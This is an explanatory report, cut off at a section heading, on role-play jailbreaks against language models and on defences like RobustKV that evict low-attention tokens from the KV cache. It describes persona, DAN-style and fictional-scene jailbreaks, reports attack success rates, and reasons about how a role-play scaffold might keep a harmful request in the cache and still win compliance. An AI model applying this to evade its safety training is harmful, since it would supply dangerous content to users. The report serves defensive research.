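# Role-play jailbreaks and defences that rank tokens by attention

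## What are role-play jailbreaks and attention-ranking defences?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. In a role-play jailbreak, the attacker makes that request part of a fiction by asking the model to speak as a character, run a game or continue a story. An attention-ranking defence uses the model's internal attention weights, which are numbers the model gives to each token (a word or a piece of a word) as it processes a prompt. The defence ranks the tokens by weight and deletes them or flags them as suspect based on their rank.

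RobustKV, a defence from 2024, deletes the tokens with the lowest weights. It is based on the observation that the harmful part of a successful jailbreak tends to be among them. Ni and Lao (2026), in *AnchorKV*, doubt that this holds in general. They call it an empirical pattern that no known mechanism guarantees, and they name role-play as a way it could fail. If the fiction makes the model attend strongly to the harmful request, the defence will keep the request and delete something else. Ni and Lao don't measure this effect, though other researchers have measured attention inside jailbreaks.

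### Attention scores

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer writes one token at a time, drawing more on some earlier tokens than on others. It computes three vectors (lists of numbers) for each token, called the query, key and value. It compares the current position's query with the earlier tokens' keys to determine how much to draw from each token's value, which carries the content.

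The comparison is a dot product, which is large when the query and a key point in similar directions. The model divides each dot product by the square root of the vectors' length, to keep the numbers in a range where training works well, and then applies the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp\left(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp\left(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)}$$

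Here *q* is the current query, *k<sub>i</sub>* is the key of token *i*, *d* is the number of entries in each vector, *n* is the number of tokens available, and *α<sub>i</sub>* is the attention score of token *i*. The model multiplies each token's value by its attention score and adds the products, so a token with a score near zero contributes almost nothing at that step.

A token's attention rank is its position when a prompt's tokens are ordered from highest to lowest attention score. Score and rank can move in opposite directions. Suppose a prompt has three tokens whose scaled dot products are 2, 1 and 0. Their attention scores are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the third token ranks last. If we then add ten filler tokens, each with a scaled dot product of −1, and change nothing else, the third token's score drops by a quarter, to 0.07, because thirteen tokens now share the same total. But it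 now ranks third out of thirteen. A rule that deletes the lowest-ranked fifth of the prompt would have started with this token before, but would now delete only filler. (In a real model, the added text would also change the query and the keys of any tokens after it, so the outcome is harder to predict.) Evidence that some text lost attention when the prompt grew therefore doesn't show that the text fell in rank.

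A transformer also doesn't produce a single list of attention scores to rank. It has many layers, and each layer runs several attention heads in parallel, each with its own learned way of producing queries, keys and values. The first transformer had eight heads per layer. In *FastKV*, Jo, Song and colleagues (2025) compared attention across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open 32-layer model from Meta. They gave it a 128,000-token input and, at each layer, picked out the 512 tokens with the highest attention, averaged over heads. The selection changed sharply between layers in roughly the first half of the model but stayed mostly the same in the second half.

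Researchers also have to choose which token's query to use. *Attention Slipping* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025), a study of how attention shifts during jailbreaks, uses the query of the last input token, when the model produces the first token of its answer. Other methods average over a window of recent tokens. As a result, "the attention on the harmful request" can refer to different quantities in different papers.

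### The KV cache and eviction

In the usual design, each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, so its key and value don't change as the answer grows. The model computes them once and stores them in the KV cache. In the first phase, prefill, the model processes the whole prompt and fills the cache. In the second, decoding, it writes the answer, using the cache for each new token and adding that token's key and value to it.

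The cache stores a key and a value for every token in every layer, so it grows in proportion to the number of tokens. *vToken* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters and 40 layers needs about 0.8 megabytes per token, or more than 25 gigabytes for a prompt of 32,000 tokens. Serving many users at once multiplies the memory needed. *Taming the Fragility of KV Cache Eviction in LLM Inference* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a 70-billion-parameter model handling eight sequences of 128,000 tokens may need up to 330 gigabytes for the cache alone. Prompts of that length are now common in some uses. *Rethinking KV Cache Eviction for Agentic LLM Serving* (Fan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) examined 665,186 requests from coding agents, which are programs that call a model repeatedly while working on a task, and found a median input of about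 132,000 tokens.

Eviction, the deletion of some tokens' entries from the cache, is one answer to the shortage. Three methods come up repeatedly in the work on jailbreaks:

- H2O, by Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *H₂O*, keeps the most recent tokens together with "heavy hitters", the tokens that have accumulated the most attention so far.
- SnapKV, by Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *SnapKV*, uses the attention of the last stretch of the prompt to choose, separately for each head, which earlier positions to keep.
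- FastKV, the method of Jo and colleagues, runs the full prompt through the early layers and then passes only the most attended tokens (plus the most recent ones) to the later layers, while each layer trims its own cache.

All three depend on attention being very uneven. Zhang and colleagues found that in almost every layer of OPT, an older open model, more than 95 per cent of attention scores were negligible, which they defined as below one per cent of the largest score for the same query. Jo and colleagues found that 512 tokens out of 128,000 received most of the attention in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If the other tokens contribute so little, a system can delete many of them and usually still answer well.

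Attention scores are only a rough guide to a token's importance. The first few tokens of a prompt, known as attention sinks, receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning, and Zhang and colleagues found that accumulated attention correlates with how often words occur together in text. A token with a high score also adds little to the output if its value vector is small. For similar reasons, *Towards Efficient Large Language Model Serving (2026)*, a survey of cache methods, advises against judging importance by attention scores alone.

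The ranking also depends on the rest of the prompt. When Li and colleagues asked different questions about the same document, the model relied on different positions in it. They also found that keeping only the top-scoring positions leaves fragments. A model might retain the country code of a phone number and invent the remaining digits, so SnapKV also keeps the neighbours of each high-scoring token.

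A token's importance can also change while the model is writing. Feng and colleagues removed half the cache during a summarising task, choosing what to keep by the attention of one recent token, weighted by the size of the values. The half they kept held 92 per cent of the total importance on average over the summary, but only 34 per cent at the worst step. Averaging over 32 recent tokens did not improve the worst step, which was 33 per cent.

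Most of this is done in research and is not the default in commercial services. According to Fan and colleagues, the mainstream serving engines vLLM and SGLang drop cache entries from the histories that have gone unused longest, and recompute them if the user comes back. Recomputing takes time, but nothing is lost from the prompt. Deleting individual tokens also fits badly with the way these engines manage memory. vLLM typically allots its cache in blocks of 16 tokens and can free a block only when every token in it has been deleted. When Gao and colleagues added token-level eviction to vLLM, 40 to 60 per cent of the allotted space was wasted. An operator who wants an attention-ranking defence would usually have to install it.

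According to *MetaDefense* (2025), a paper on a rival defence, RobustKV also ranks tokens by attention and evicts the low-ranked ones, then recomputes the cache. H2O and SnapKV evict these tokens because the answer can do without them, whereas RobustKV evicts them to try to change the answer.

### Jailbreaks and their parts

Developers train chat models to decline certain requests, such as requests for help with weapons or fraud. A jailbreak has to get past this refusal training. Hu and colleagues divide a jailbreak into the harmful request, which they call the "unsafe prototype", and everything the attacker puts around it to obtain an answer, which this report calls the scaffold. A scaffold can come before the request, after it or on both sides. In a role-play jailbreak, the scaffold asks the model to speak as a character or within a fiction. Role-play scaffolds vary considerably in where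 they put the request and how openly they state it.

Much of the evidence about attention comes from attacks that need not involve role-play. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) adds a suffix, usually gibberish, after the harmful request and optimises the suffix token by token to make a compliant reply more likely. AutoDAN runs an evolutionary search over human-written templates, so the text it adds is readable and can surround the request. AdvPrompter is a separate language model trained to write fluent additions to a harmful request. Many-shot prompts place a series of invented exchanges, in which an assistant complies with harmful questions, before the real one. The requests often come from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful instructions. Ni and Lao draw on it, as do Hu and colleagues.

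### Attack success rate

Researchers measure how well an attack or defence works using the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. The judge is nearly always a program, and two kinds are common.

The simpler method searches the reply for refusal phrases, such as an apology or a statement that the model cannot help, and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. Ni and Lao use this method. It is quick to run and easy to repeat, but it can err in both directions. A reply that apologises and then gives the information anyway counts as a refusal, and a nonsense reply counts as a success. The second error is a concern when the defence deletes parts of the prompt, because a model missing part of the question may well give an irrelevant answer. Ni and Lao report that models with heavily compressed caches sometimes give stock replies unrelated to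 the question, such as lists of mental-health resources, which phrase matching could easily count as successful attacks.

The other kind of judge is a trained classifier, a second language model that labels the reply as safe or unsafe. Hu and colleagues use the classifier from HarmBench, a public benchmark for attacks on language models. It labels a reply based on its content, so harmless nonsense should not count as a successful attack. However, the classifier makes errors, and another classifier may label the same reply differently.

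ASR also depends on the choice of prompts. To compare defences, Hu and colleagues assembled a test set from jailbreaks that had already worked, so the ASR without any defence was 1.00 on all four of their models. When they ran GCG afresh against the same models, also without a defence, the average ASR was 0.42, with 0.11 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.63 on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. An ASR of 0.50 with a defence would therefore be a large improvement on the first test but worse than the undefended average on the second. Differences in ASR within one paper, where the prompts, model and judge stay fixed, are much safer to interpret than differences between papers.

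## How is evicting low-attention tokens meant to stop a jailbreak?

RobustKV evicts tokens by attention rank alone, so it can remove a harmful request without recognising it as harmful. As Ni and Lao summarise the reasoning, a jailbreak works only if its scaffold draws more attention than the harmful request, which tends to leave the request's tokens at the bottom of the ranking.

### The procedure

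RobustKV's developers presented it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Ni and Lao describe part of how it works and *MetaDefense* describes another part. Together, their accounts give this procedure:

1. The model processes the whole prompt, and the defence records how much attention each token receives.
2. The defence ranks the tokens by attention.
3. It evicts the lowest-ranked share of tokens, typically 20 per cent, at every attention head.
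4. It recomputes the KV cache.
5. The model writes its answer from the new cache.

Recomputing the cache probably matters for security. In the later layers, a token's key and value depend on earlier tokens, so the cache entries for any text after the harmful request contain some information about it. That information would stay in the cache if the defence deleted only the request's own entries. Recomputing the cache from the remaining tokens would remove it.

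Neither account specifies whether each head uses its own ranking or all heads share one. A shared ranking would remove a low-ranked request from the whole model, while separate rankings could remove it from some heads and leave it in others.

The two passes add modestly to the time per query in *MetaDefense*'s tests, although the paper calls the overhead high. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, adding RobustKV raised the average time from 4.64 to 4.99 seconds with RepNoise and from 4.59 to 4.91 seconds with Vaccine, both of which are defences that developers apply during training. Memory use stayed the same. Ni and Lao also note that RobustKV's developers report no memory savings, so it isn't a substitute for the compression methods it resembles.

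The deletion affects harmless prompts too. *MetaDefense* points out that low-attention tokens include modifiers and function words that affect a sentence's meaning. In its news classification tests, adding RobustKV to RepNoise lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 2.1 percentage points across four fine-tuned versions of the model. Adding it to Vaccine lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 1.3 points.

### The argument behind it

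The case for RobustKV rests on a chain of claims:

1. A jailbreak works only if its scaffold draws attention away from the harmful request.
2. Attention is limited, because the scores at each head add up to one.
3. The request's tokens therefore rank near the bottom.
4. Evicting the bottom of the ranking therefore removes the request.
5. A model can't answer a request that is no longer in its cache.

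Only the limit on attention follows from arithmetic alone. The softmax function fixes the total, so attention given to the scaffold isn't available for the request, but this doesn't determine which of them gets more.

The first claim, that a successful scaffold has to draw attention away from the request, is an empirical one. Hu and colleagues report such a shift across several models and attacks, and a later section examines their measurements. The claim is plausible because a request with very little attention weight contributes little to the model's output, and so is less likely to trigger a refusal. But a scaffold could also work by changing how the model interprets the request. If a story presents a dangerous question as a line of dialogue, the model might attend closely to the question and still answer it, because its refusal training included few questions in that form. Ni and Lao's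 objection about role-play applies to this first claim.

Whether eviction removes the whole request depends on the prompt's length as well as the ranking. If a request has 15 tokens and the attacker adds a 30-token suffix, RobustKV would evict 9 of the 45 tokens, so at least 6 of the request's tokens would survive even if they all ranked last. If the attacker uses a 300-token story instead, RobustKV would evict 63 tokens, which is enough to remove the request, but only if all 15 of its tokens rank among the lowest 63.

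Testing is also needed to establish whether the model can still answer after the eviction. In *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, Chen, Geh and colleagues (2026) tested five eviction methods on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, using prompts with several instructions. As the methods deleted more of the cache, the models followed some instructions much less often than others and effectively ignored a few. In one experiment, the prompt included an instruction to keep the prompt secret and another about how to reply. When the secrecy instruction came first, SnapKV deleted much more of it than of the other instruction, and the models began to reveal the prompt while still replying in the required way.

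This supports the idea that models stop acting on text once it is deleted from the cache. It is weaker evidence about jailbreaks, where the surrounding story may contain enough hints for the model to infer what the attacker wanted. The deletion may also be incomplete. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the models kept following the better-preserved instruction even when the method had deleted most of the cache, so a harmful request might still work after losing some of its tokens. Partial deletion could even remove the words that would have triggered a refusal.

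### A worked example

A 20-token prompt might have 4 tokens in the harmful request and 16 in the scaffold. RobustKV evicts 20 per cent, or 4 tokens. The table shows what happens at one head under four invented sets of attention scores, each adding up to one.

| Attention pattern | Request tokens | Scaffold tokens | Request's total share | Tokens evicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold dominates | 0.01 each | 0.06 each | 0.04 | All 4 request tokens |
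| Request dominates | 0.13 each | 0.03 each | 0.52 | 4 scaffold tokens |
| Uneven request | Two at 0.13, two at 0.01 | 0.045 each | 0.28 | 2 request tokens, 2 scaffold tokens |
| One dominant scaffold token | 0.04 each | One at 0.60, fifteen at 0.016 | 0.16 | 4 scaffold tokens |

The defence works as intended when the scaffold dominates the attention scores. The request's four tokens then have the lowest scores, so RobustKV deletes them and leaves the model with only the scaffold.

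When the request dominates, RobustKV leaves it intact and deletes a quarter of the scaffold. Ni and Lao think role-play could produce this outcome. If the model then spread its attention over the remaining tokens in the same proportions, the request's share would rise from 0.52 to 0.59, though in practice the recomputation would change the scores in less predictable ways.

The uneven case is probably closer to real text, since some words in a request receive more attention than others. In this case, RobustKV deletes half of the request. The effect would depend on which words it deletes, because the request may stay clear without its grammatical words but become unclear without its main noun.

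In the last case, the scaffold gets 84 per cent of the attention, yet the request is not evicted. One scaffold token takes most of that attention, and the other fifteen rank below the request. A scaffold can therefore get most of the attention without pushing the request to the bottom of the ranking. Comparing average attention per token is a stricter test, but it would also be misleading here. The request makes up 20 per cent of the prompt and gets only 16 per cent of the attention, so its tokens score below the scaffold's average even though they outrank nearly all of the scaffold's tokens.

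Real prompts do contain dominant tokens of this kind. *Protection Is (Nearly) All You Need* (2026) describes a pilot experiment with 30 examples on Qwen2.5-3B in which the first token absorbed most of the attention that went to the start of the text. Other tokens near the prompt's boundaries received very little, although the model needed them to answer well. Such tokens could take some of the lowest places in the ranking, which RobustKV's argument assumes the harmful request will fill. A defence could set the first token aside before comparing the scaffold with the request, but the low-scoring boundary tokens would still be a problem.

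### Evidence from ordinary eviction

If the argument is right, eviction methods designed only to save memory should also stop some jailbreaks. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) predict this in *When Efficiency Meets Safety* and call the effect "malicious semantic eviction". They tested SnapKV on four open models with about 7 billion parameters each, using 50 requests from AdvBench. A second language model scored the replies, and only those with the top score counted as successful attacks.

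The results for GCG, the attack that adds an optimised suffix, fit the prediction. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attack success rate fell from 54 per cent with the full cache to 32 per cent when SnapKV kept 128 tokens, and to 16 per cent when it kept 32. On Vicuna, another open model, the rate fell from 86 per cent to 80 per cent with 128 tokens and 76 per cent with 32.

For ReNeLLM, an attack that rewrites the request and places it inside a scenario such as a coding task, the amount of deletion made a large difference:

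| Model | Full cache | 256 tokens kept | 32 tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 82% | 78% | 32% |
| Mistral | 90% | 82% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 | 78% | 74% | 24% |

With 256 tokens kept, most attacks on these three models still worked. The large drop came when SnapKV kept only 32 tokens. That deletes more than RobustKV's usual fifth of any prompt over 40 tokens, and much more of a long prompt. A model left with so little of its prompt may not answer anything usefully, so the drop doesn't show that SnapKV singled out the harmful request.

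Ma and colleagues also tested in-context attacks, which put invented examples of harmful compliance before the request. With SnapKV, the ASR of these attacks stayed at 50 per cent on Vicuna and rose from 80 to between 84 and 88 per cent on Mistral, a difference of two to four prompts out of 50. The argument for eviction therefore doesn't seem to apply equally to every kind of scaffold.

The direct evidence for the mechanism is limited. Ma and colleagues show a visualisation of attention moving from a request to an adversarial suffix, and a plot in which SnapKV makes the model's internal representations of harmful requests look more like those of harmless ones. Neither shows how many of the request's tokens SnapKV deleted. Ma and colleagues also offer a different explanation for the GCG results. GCG tunes its suffix on a model with a full cache, so the suffix may stop working when compression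 changes the model's computations, whether or not the request is still in the cache. That explanation wouldn't apply to handwritten role-play scaffolds, which aren't tuned token by token to a particular model.

### The evasiveness dilemma

An attacker who knows about RobustKV could try to make the harmful request more prominent to avoid eviction. According to Ni and Lao, RobustKV's developers argue that this creates an "evasiveness dilemma", because raising the request's attention rank makes it harder to get past the model's safeguards. A request with enough attention to survive should also influence the answer more, and so be more likely to trigger the refusal that the scaffold was supposed to prevent.

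The strength of the dilemma depends on two thresholds. As a simplification, suppose the attention score of each token in a request measures the request's prominence. RobustKV deletes the request if the score is below an eviction threshold, and the model refuses if the score is above a refusal threshold. If the eviction threshold is 0.05 and the refusal threshold is 0.04, the attacker can't succeed at any score, because the model refuses every request that RobustKV keeps. If the refusal threshold is 0.08 instead, RobustKV keeps a request scoring 0.06 and the model answers it.

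Nothing in how attention is calculated guarantees that the refusal threshold is lower than the eviction threshold. The eviction threshold depends on the scores of the other tokens in the prompt, while the refusal threshold depends on the model's training and on how the scaffold presents the request. An operator could narrow any gap by evicting more than 20 per cent of tokens, which would raise the eviction threshold, but harmless prompts would also lose more of their content.

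Ni and Lao take the trade-off as a reason to look for a different signal, since an adaptive attacker can manipulate attention rank. RobustKV's developers can reasonably reply that manipulating it has a drawback for the attacker. But this drawback only makes attacks harder. To rule them out, the developers would have to show that no scaffold an attacker might use leaves a gap between the thresholds.

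To exploit such a gap, a role-play prompt would have to keep the words that carry the request's meaning out of the bottom fifth of its tokens, ranked by attention, at enough heads for the model to use them. The model would also have to comply despite giving the request that much attention. Finally, the fiction would have to work after losing some of its own text, because RobustKV deletes a fifth of the prompt even when it misses the request. A long, repetitive story could probably still work after losing that much, whereas a short suffix tuned token by token might not.

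*MetaDefense* reports that harmful requests, including ones in a role-play template, form separate groups from harmless ones in a model's internal representations, even though existing defences often fail to make the model refuse them. This is some indirect evidence that a model can hold information about a request's harmfulness and still comply. It doesn't show that the request received a lot of attention, so it supports only part of the role-play objection.

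The dilemma also depends on the attacker being able to change only the prompt. *MetaDefense* argues that fine-tuning the model can raise the attention on harmful tokens, so that RobustKV keeps them, and can also weaken the model's tendency to refuse. Unlike an ordinary role-play prompt, this attack requires access to training.

### The stability assumption

Eviction methods use the attention scores available at one point to choose which cache entries to delete, then apply that choice to everything the model writes afterwards. This relies on what Feng and colleagues call the stability assumption, that a fixed subset of cache entries stays important throughout generation.

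In Feng and colleagues' summarising experiment from the previous section, the assumption failed repeatedly. At 89 steps, the retained half of the cache held less than 50 per cent of the total importance. They repeated the test on six datasets, averaging the scores of several recent tokens to choose what to keep. At the worst step, the retained entries held between 28 and 47 per cent of the total importance. Ranking entries mainly by their highest recent score instead of their average raised those figures to between 50 and 62 per cent.

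Other studies find that tokens can lose attention and later regain it. *LazyEviction* (2025) reports this pattern in more than 80 per cent of the attention maps it examined on reasoning tasks. *G-KV* (2025) divided the last 512 tokens of a model's output into four windows and used each window to rank the earlier tokens. The top-ranked tokens differed between windows, and the differences were larger when the method kept fewer tokens.

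This instability is a problem for a method meant to save memory, because the model may later need something the method has deleted, but it can help a defence. Ma and colleagues suggest that many jailbreaks at first draw attention away from the harmful request, and that the model recovers the attacker's intent as it writes. If RobustKV deletes the request while its rank is low, the model can't attend to it later.

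That advantage depends on permanent deletion, which some newer compression methods avoid. *QEvict* (2026) keeps moderately important tokens in a compressed form and restores them to full precision if they become important again. In one test, it kept 19.7 per cent of the cache at full precision and 42.6 per cent in compressed form, and deleted only 35.7 per cent. This should help with long documents, but it could let a model recover a harmful request that had ranked low at first.

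Unstable rankings can also weaken the defence. If the harmful request ranks high when RobustKV measures attention, it stays in the cache even if its rank falls soon afterwards. Measuring at a different point may therefore give a different result for the same prompt.

RobustKV deletes relatively few tokens, but this difficulty remains. Two rankings of a 100-token prompt could lead to the deletion of completely different sets of 20 tokens and still have 60 of their 80 retained tokens in common. The rankings would look fairly consistent by the usual measure of overlap between retained tokens, yet one could remove a harmful request of a dozen tokens while the other left it intact.

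## Which jailbreaks use role-play, and where do they put the harmful request?

Ni and Lao's objection concerns jailbreaks with "role-playing scaffolds", but they don't name a particular kind. Role-play jailbreaks differ in where the scaffold appears, whether the harmful request keeps its original wording, and whether the request is one block of text or spread through a whole story. All three differences matter for a defence that ranks tokens by attention.

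The position of the harmful request matters because only text before it can change its keys and values in later layers. Text after the request can still compete with it for attention, and supplies the queries for methods that rank tokens from the end of the prompt. H2O and FastKV are also more likely to keep a request at the very end, because they keep the most recent tokens whatever their rank.

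A prompt's wording and layout determine whether the request's tokens can be identified. Researchers must identify them to measure the attention on the request. A defence can delete the request without identifying its tokens, but only if they all rank low together.

### Families of role-play

The simplest role-play jailbreaks assign the model a persona. *SoK* (2026), which classifies prompt injections (attacks that insert unwanted instructions into a model's input), lists villains, personality traits and jobs among the personas attackers use. The persona usually comes before the harmful request, often in the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions for a conversation.

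Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, adapted 35 personas from novels and films and tested them in three positions. In the system prompt, the most effective persona lowered the refusal rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on AdvBench requests to 47.5 per cent. The lowest refusal rate was 62.7 per cent with the persona at the start of the user's message and 84.8 per cent with it at the end. Position made little difference on the larger GPT-4o, which refused at least 93.7 per cent of requests in all three.

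These personas weren't tied to any particular request, so the request could stay verbatim and in one block. That gives RobustKV a compact target. If the persona is short, though, the fifth of the prompt that RobustKV deletes may be too small to cover the whole request, as with a short suffix.

Even a harmless persona can affect safety. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) tested ordinary role prompts from a public collection. A philosophy tutor role raised the jailbreak success rate by 50 percentage points, while a performance engineer role, which concerns code optimisation, lowered it by 10 points.

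Other jailbreaks ask the model to play a game or to imitate an imaginary AI with no restrictions. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) classifies the imaginary AI as a form of role-play and the game as a way of making a request look harmless. The best-known examples are the DAN ("Do Anything Now") prompts, which combine a fictional frame with instructions that conflict with the model's safety training. The rules of the fiction can come before or after the request. The request may appear verbatim, but in a game it can also become one of the rules, such as the action a player must take to win. It is then hard to tell which tokens belong to the request and which to the scaffold.

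A fictional scene places the harmful request in a story, script or dialogue, often with text before and after it. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) study this arrangement with four scaffolds they wrote. Each scaffold has a persona before the request, a scenario around it, and a task, rules and output instructions after it. The request appears verbatim in one block.

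Chowdhury and colleagues then tested all eight combinations of including or omitting the persona, the scenario and the closing instructions. They found that a component with little effect alone could have a large effect when the others were present. If RobustKV deletes part of the scaffold instead of the request, the effect on the attack may therefore depend on which component loses tokens.

Language models can also write the role-play text. *GUARD* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses several models to write and revise a scenario while leaving the request unchanged. *CARES* (2025), a safety benchmark for medical models, has a model reword the request from a character's point of view without adding a story. This keeps the request's meaning but changes its words, and leaves hardly any scaffold to separate from it.

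| Family | Position of the scaffold | Wording of the request | Layout of the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned persona | Usually before | Usually verbatim | One block |
| Game or imaginary AI | Before, after or both | Verbatim or turned into a rule | One block or part of the rules |
| Fictional scene | Often both sides | Verbatim or reworded | One block or spread through the story |
| Model-written, as in GUARD | Before | Verbatim | One block |
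| Model-written, as in CARES | Little or no separate scaffold | Reworded | Merged with the character's voice |

Real prompts often combine these forms. Giarrusso and colleagues labelled 1,364 conversations in which people tried to break a model's safeguards, and gave most of them more than one label. Role-play appeared with other techniques 331 times, and in 240 of those cases the role was an imaginary AI.

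### Requests with no short removable part

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) audits six jailbreak defences. It calls a jailbreak "semantic" if it is fluent text with perplexity in the normal range and contains no short sequence of tokens whose removal would neutralise the attack. Perplexity measures how unlikely a piece of text is according to a language model, and the gibberish suffixes from GCG usually score very high.

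Most role-play jailbreaks are fluent, but whether they meet the second condition depends on what the defence tries to remove. Several defences in the audit rely on the assumption that removing or disrupting text the attacker has added, such as a suffix, will leave a plain harmful request for the model or a filter to reject. A role-play scaffold has no such short suffix. RobustKV instead tries to remove the request itself, and the prompts of Chowdhury and colleagues contain a short, clearly marked one. Removing it would leave a story with nothing harmful to answer. A prompt can therefore count as semantic for a defence that removes suffixes and still give RobustKV a clear target.

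When the harmful request is spread through the story, there is no single group of tokens for a defence to remove from the cache. One sentence might indicate the subject, another the goal and a third the amount of detail wanted, and the plot might need all three. The long role-play prompt that Pratap and colleagues print as a representative example mentions forbidden subjects in its premise, character descriptions and sample dialogue. In a prompt like this, no boundary separates the request from the scaffold.

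A harmful goal is even harder to delete when the story repeats it. If a story states the goal in three places, and the defence has an independent 70 per cent chance of deleting each statement, it will delete all three only 34 per cent of the time.

But spreading a request out can also make it easier to disrupt. If the three places hold different details and the model needs all of them, the defence only has to delete one. With the same 70 per cent chance of deleting each, it would delete at least one 97 per cent of the time. The attack could still work if the model can guess the missing detail from the rest of the story, which is probably easier with a coherent story than with a list of unrelated facts.

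The role-play objection is also difficult to test when the request is spread through the story. To show that role-play raises the attention on a request, researchers need to compare the same text with and without the role-play. They can do this if the prompt quotes the request word for word in one block, but not if the request exists only as part of the plot. If the request is reworded, they would have to separate the effect of the new wording from the effect of the fiction.

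An attacker can also split a request across messages so that no single message states it. Pratap and colleagues tested six models in four-turn conversations, with a monitor checking each turn. All six gave harmful answers in some conversations, including the four models that had refused every attack made in a single message. These conversations need not involve role-play, but they show that a request can still work when it is spread over several messages.

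### How often role-play jailbreaks work

Published success rates for role-play jailbreaks range from almost zero to more than 80 per cent, partly because studies test different models and use different judges.

In the persona study, the measured effect of the jailbreak depended on how replies were judged. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used an evolutionary search to find personas that reduce refusals. With the best persona for GPT-4o-mini in the system prompt, its refusal rate on 520 AdvBench requests fell from 98.7 to 1.3 per cent, according to a trained refusal classifier. But the share of replies that GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, labelled harmful rose only from 4.8 to 5.0 per cent, or by about one reply. Instead of refusing, the model usually deflected the question or gave an answer without harmful content.

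In another test, the same researchers selected personas by how many harmful answers they produced. On TrustLLM, a second collection of jailbreak prompts, GPT-4o-mini's ASR was 45.1 per cent with the new persona, compared with 28.8 per cent with the persona selected for low refusals, although the model also refused more requests with the new persona (23.7 per cent, compared with 3.4 per cent).

The original persona did make other attacks stronger. Combining it with PAP, an attack that rewrites requests using persuasion techniques, raised the ASR on AdvBench from 48.1 to 68.1 per cent. Removing the refusal may therefore help an attacker who has another way to make the model answer. The effect of the persona alone also varied between models. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Ni and Lao tested, it lowered refusals on AdvBench only from 99.6 to 87.5 per cent.

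GUARD's results should be treated with similar caution. Jin and colleagues reported success rates from 78.6 per cent on ChatGPT, which then ran GPT-3.5, to 86.0 per cent on Vicuna-13B. They counted a reply as a success if its meaning was different enough from a standard refusal, so a harmless or irrelevant answer could count.

Human attackers had less success when Giarrusso and colleagues had 48 master's students attack Minerva-7B, an Italian and English model. The students used role-play and fictional framing in 51.0 per cent of conversations, more than any other family of techniques, and the attack succeeded in 15.1 per cent of those. When they used no particular technique, the success rate was 6.4 per cent. Role-play may not explain the whole difference, because most conversations combined several techniques. In some tasks, the students were also trying to extract a hidden word or part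 of the system prompt, not dangerous information.

More recent open models differ sharply in how well they resist jailbreaks. Pratap and colleagues collected 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources, including role-play, personas and hypothetical scenarios. Without any defence, the attack success rate was zero on Gemma 4, DeepSeek-R1, OLMo 3.1 and Qwen 3.6, but 24 per cent on Phi-4 and 56 per cent on Granite 4.1. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, classified the replies, and three people checked some of its labels. These prompts would be of little use for testing a defence on the four resistant models, because there would be no successful attacks to stop.

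Fixed prompts also did poorly against two Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used 7,826 harmful requests to test these models and the newer Fable 5.1, and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. His results differ greatly between fixed transformations of a request and attacks in which another model rewrites it:

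| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six fixed transformations, pooled | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewrite (PAP) | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated rewriting (PAIR), incomplete | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not tested |
| Tree search over rewrites (TAP) | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The six fixed transformations were a DAN-style role-play, encoding the request, writing it in a cipher, splitting it into parts, adding examples and presenting it as an encyclopedia article. Franco gives no separate success rate for role-play, but his totals show how high it could be. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 each faced 46,956 attempts, exactly six for each request, which suggests that each transformation ran once per request. If role-play had produced all 80 successes against Opus 4.8, its rate would be only 1.0 per cent. If it had produced all 17 against Fable 5, its rate would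 be 0.2 per cent.

Role-play may still work on these models. PAP, which rewrites each request individually, also uses role-play, along with appeals to authority and hypothetical cases. It succeeded much more often than the fixed transformations, although again there is no separate figure for role-play. Comparisons with Fable 5.1 are less certain because Franco used a newer attacker model against it. The rates are also lower bounds, since the five judges saw only replies that a faster automatic scorer had already marked as harmful.

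Franco also read a random sample of the PAP successes against Fable 5.1. About a fifth began with a refusal, a warning or educational language and then supplied the requested content. A judge that searches for refusal phrases could miss these successes.

For an attention-ranking defence, the difference between fixed and rewritten prompts matters more than the overall rates. RobustKV can most easily locate a harmful request that appears verbatim inside a fixed role-play prompt, but this kind of attack seems to have almost stopped working on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The attacks that still work on those models often change the request's wording, which makes it harder to locate. RobustKV is more likely to be used on open models, because an operator needs access to the KV cache to install it. Some open models remain vulnerable to fixed prompts, and Chowdhury and colleagues found that role-play could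 overturn refusals of verbatim requests in three model families.

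## Does role-play raise or lower attention to the harmful request?

In most published measurements, the harmful request loses attention inside a jailbreak, but Ni and Lao suggest that role-play can make it gain attention. Few of those measurements come from role-play prompts, and most record the request's share of attention, whereas RobustKV acts on its rank.

### The source of the claim

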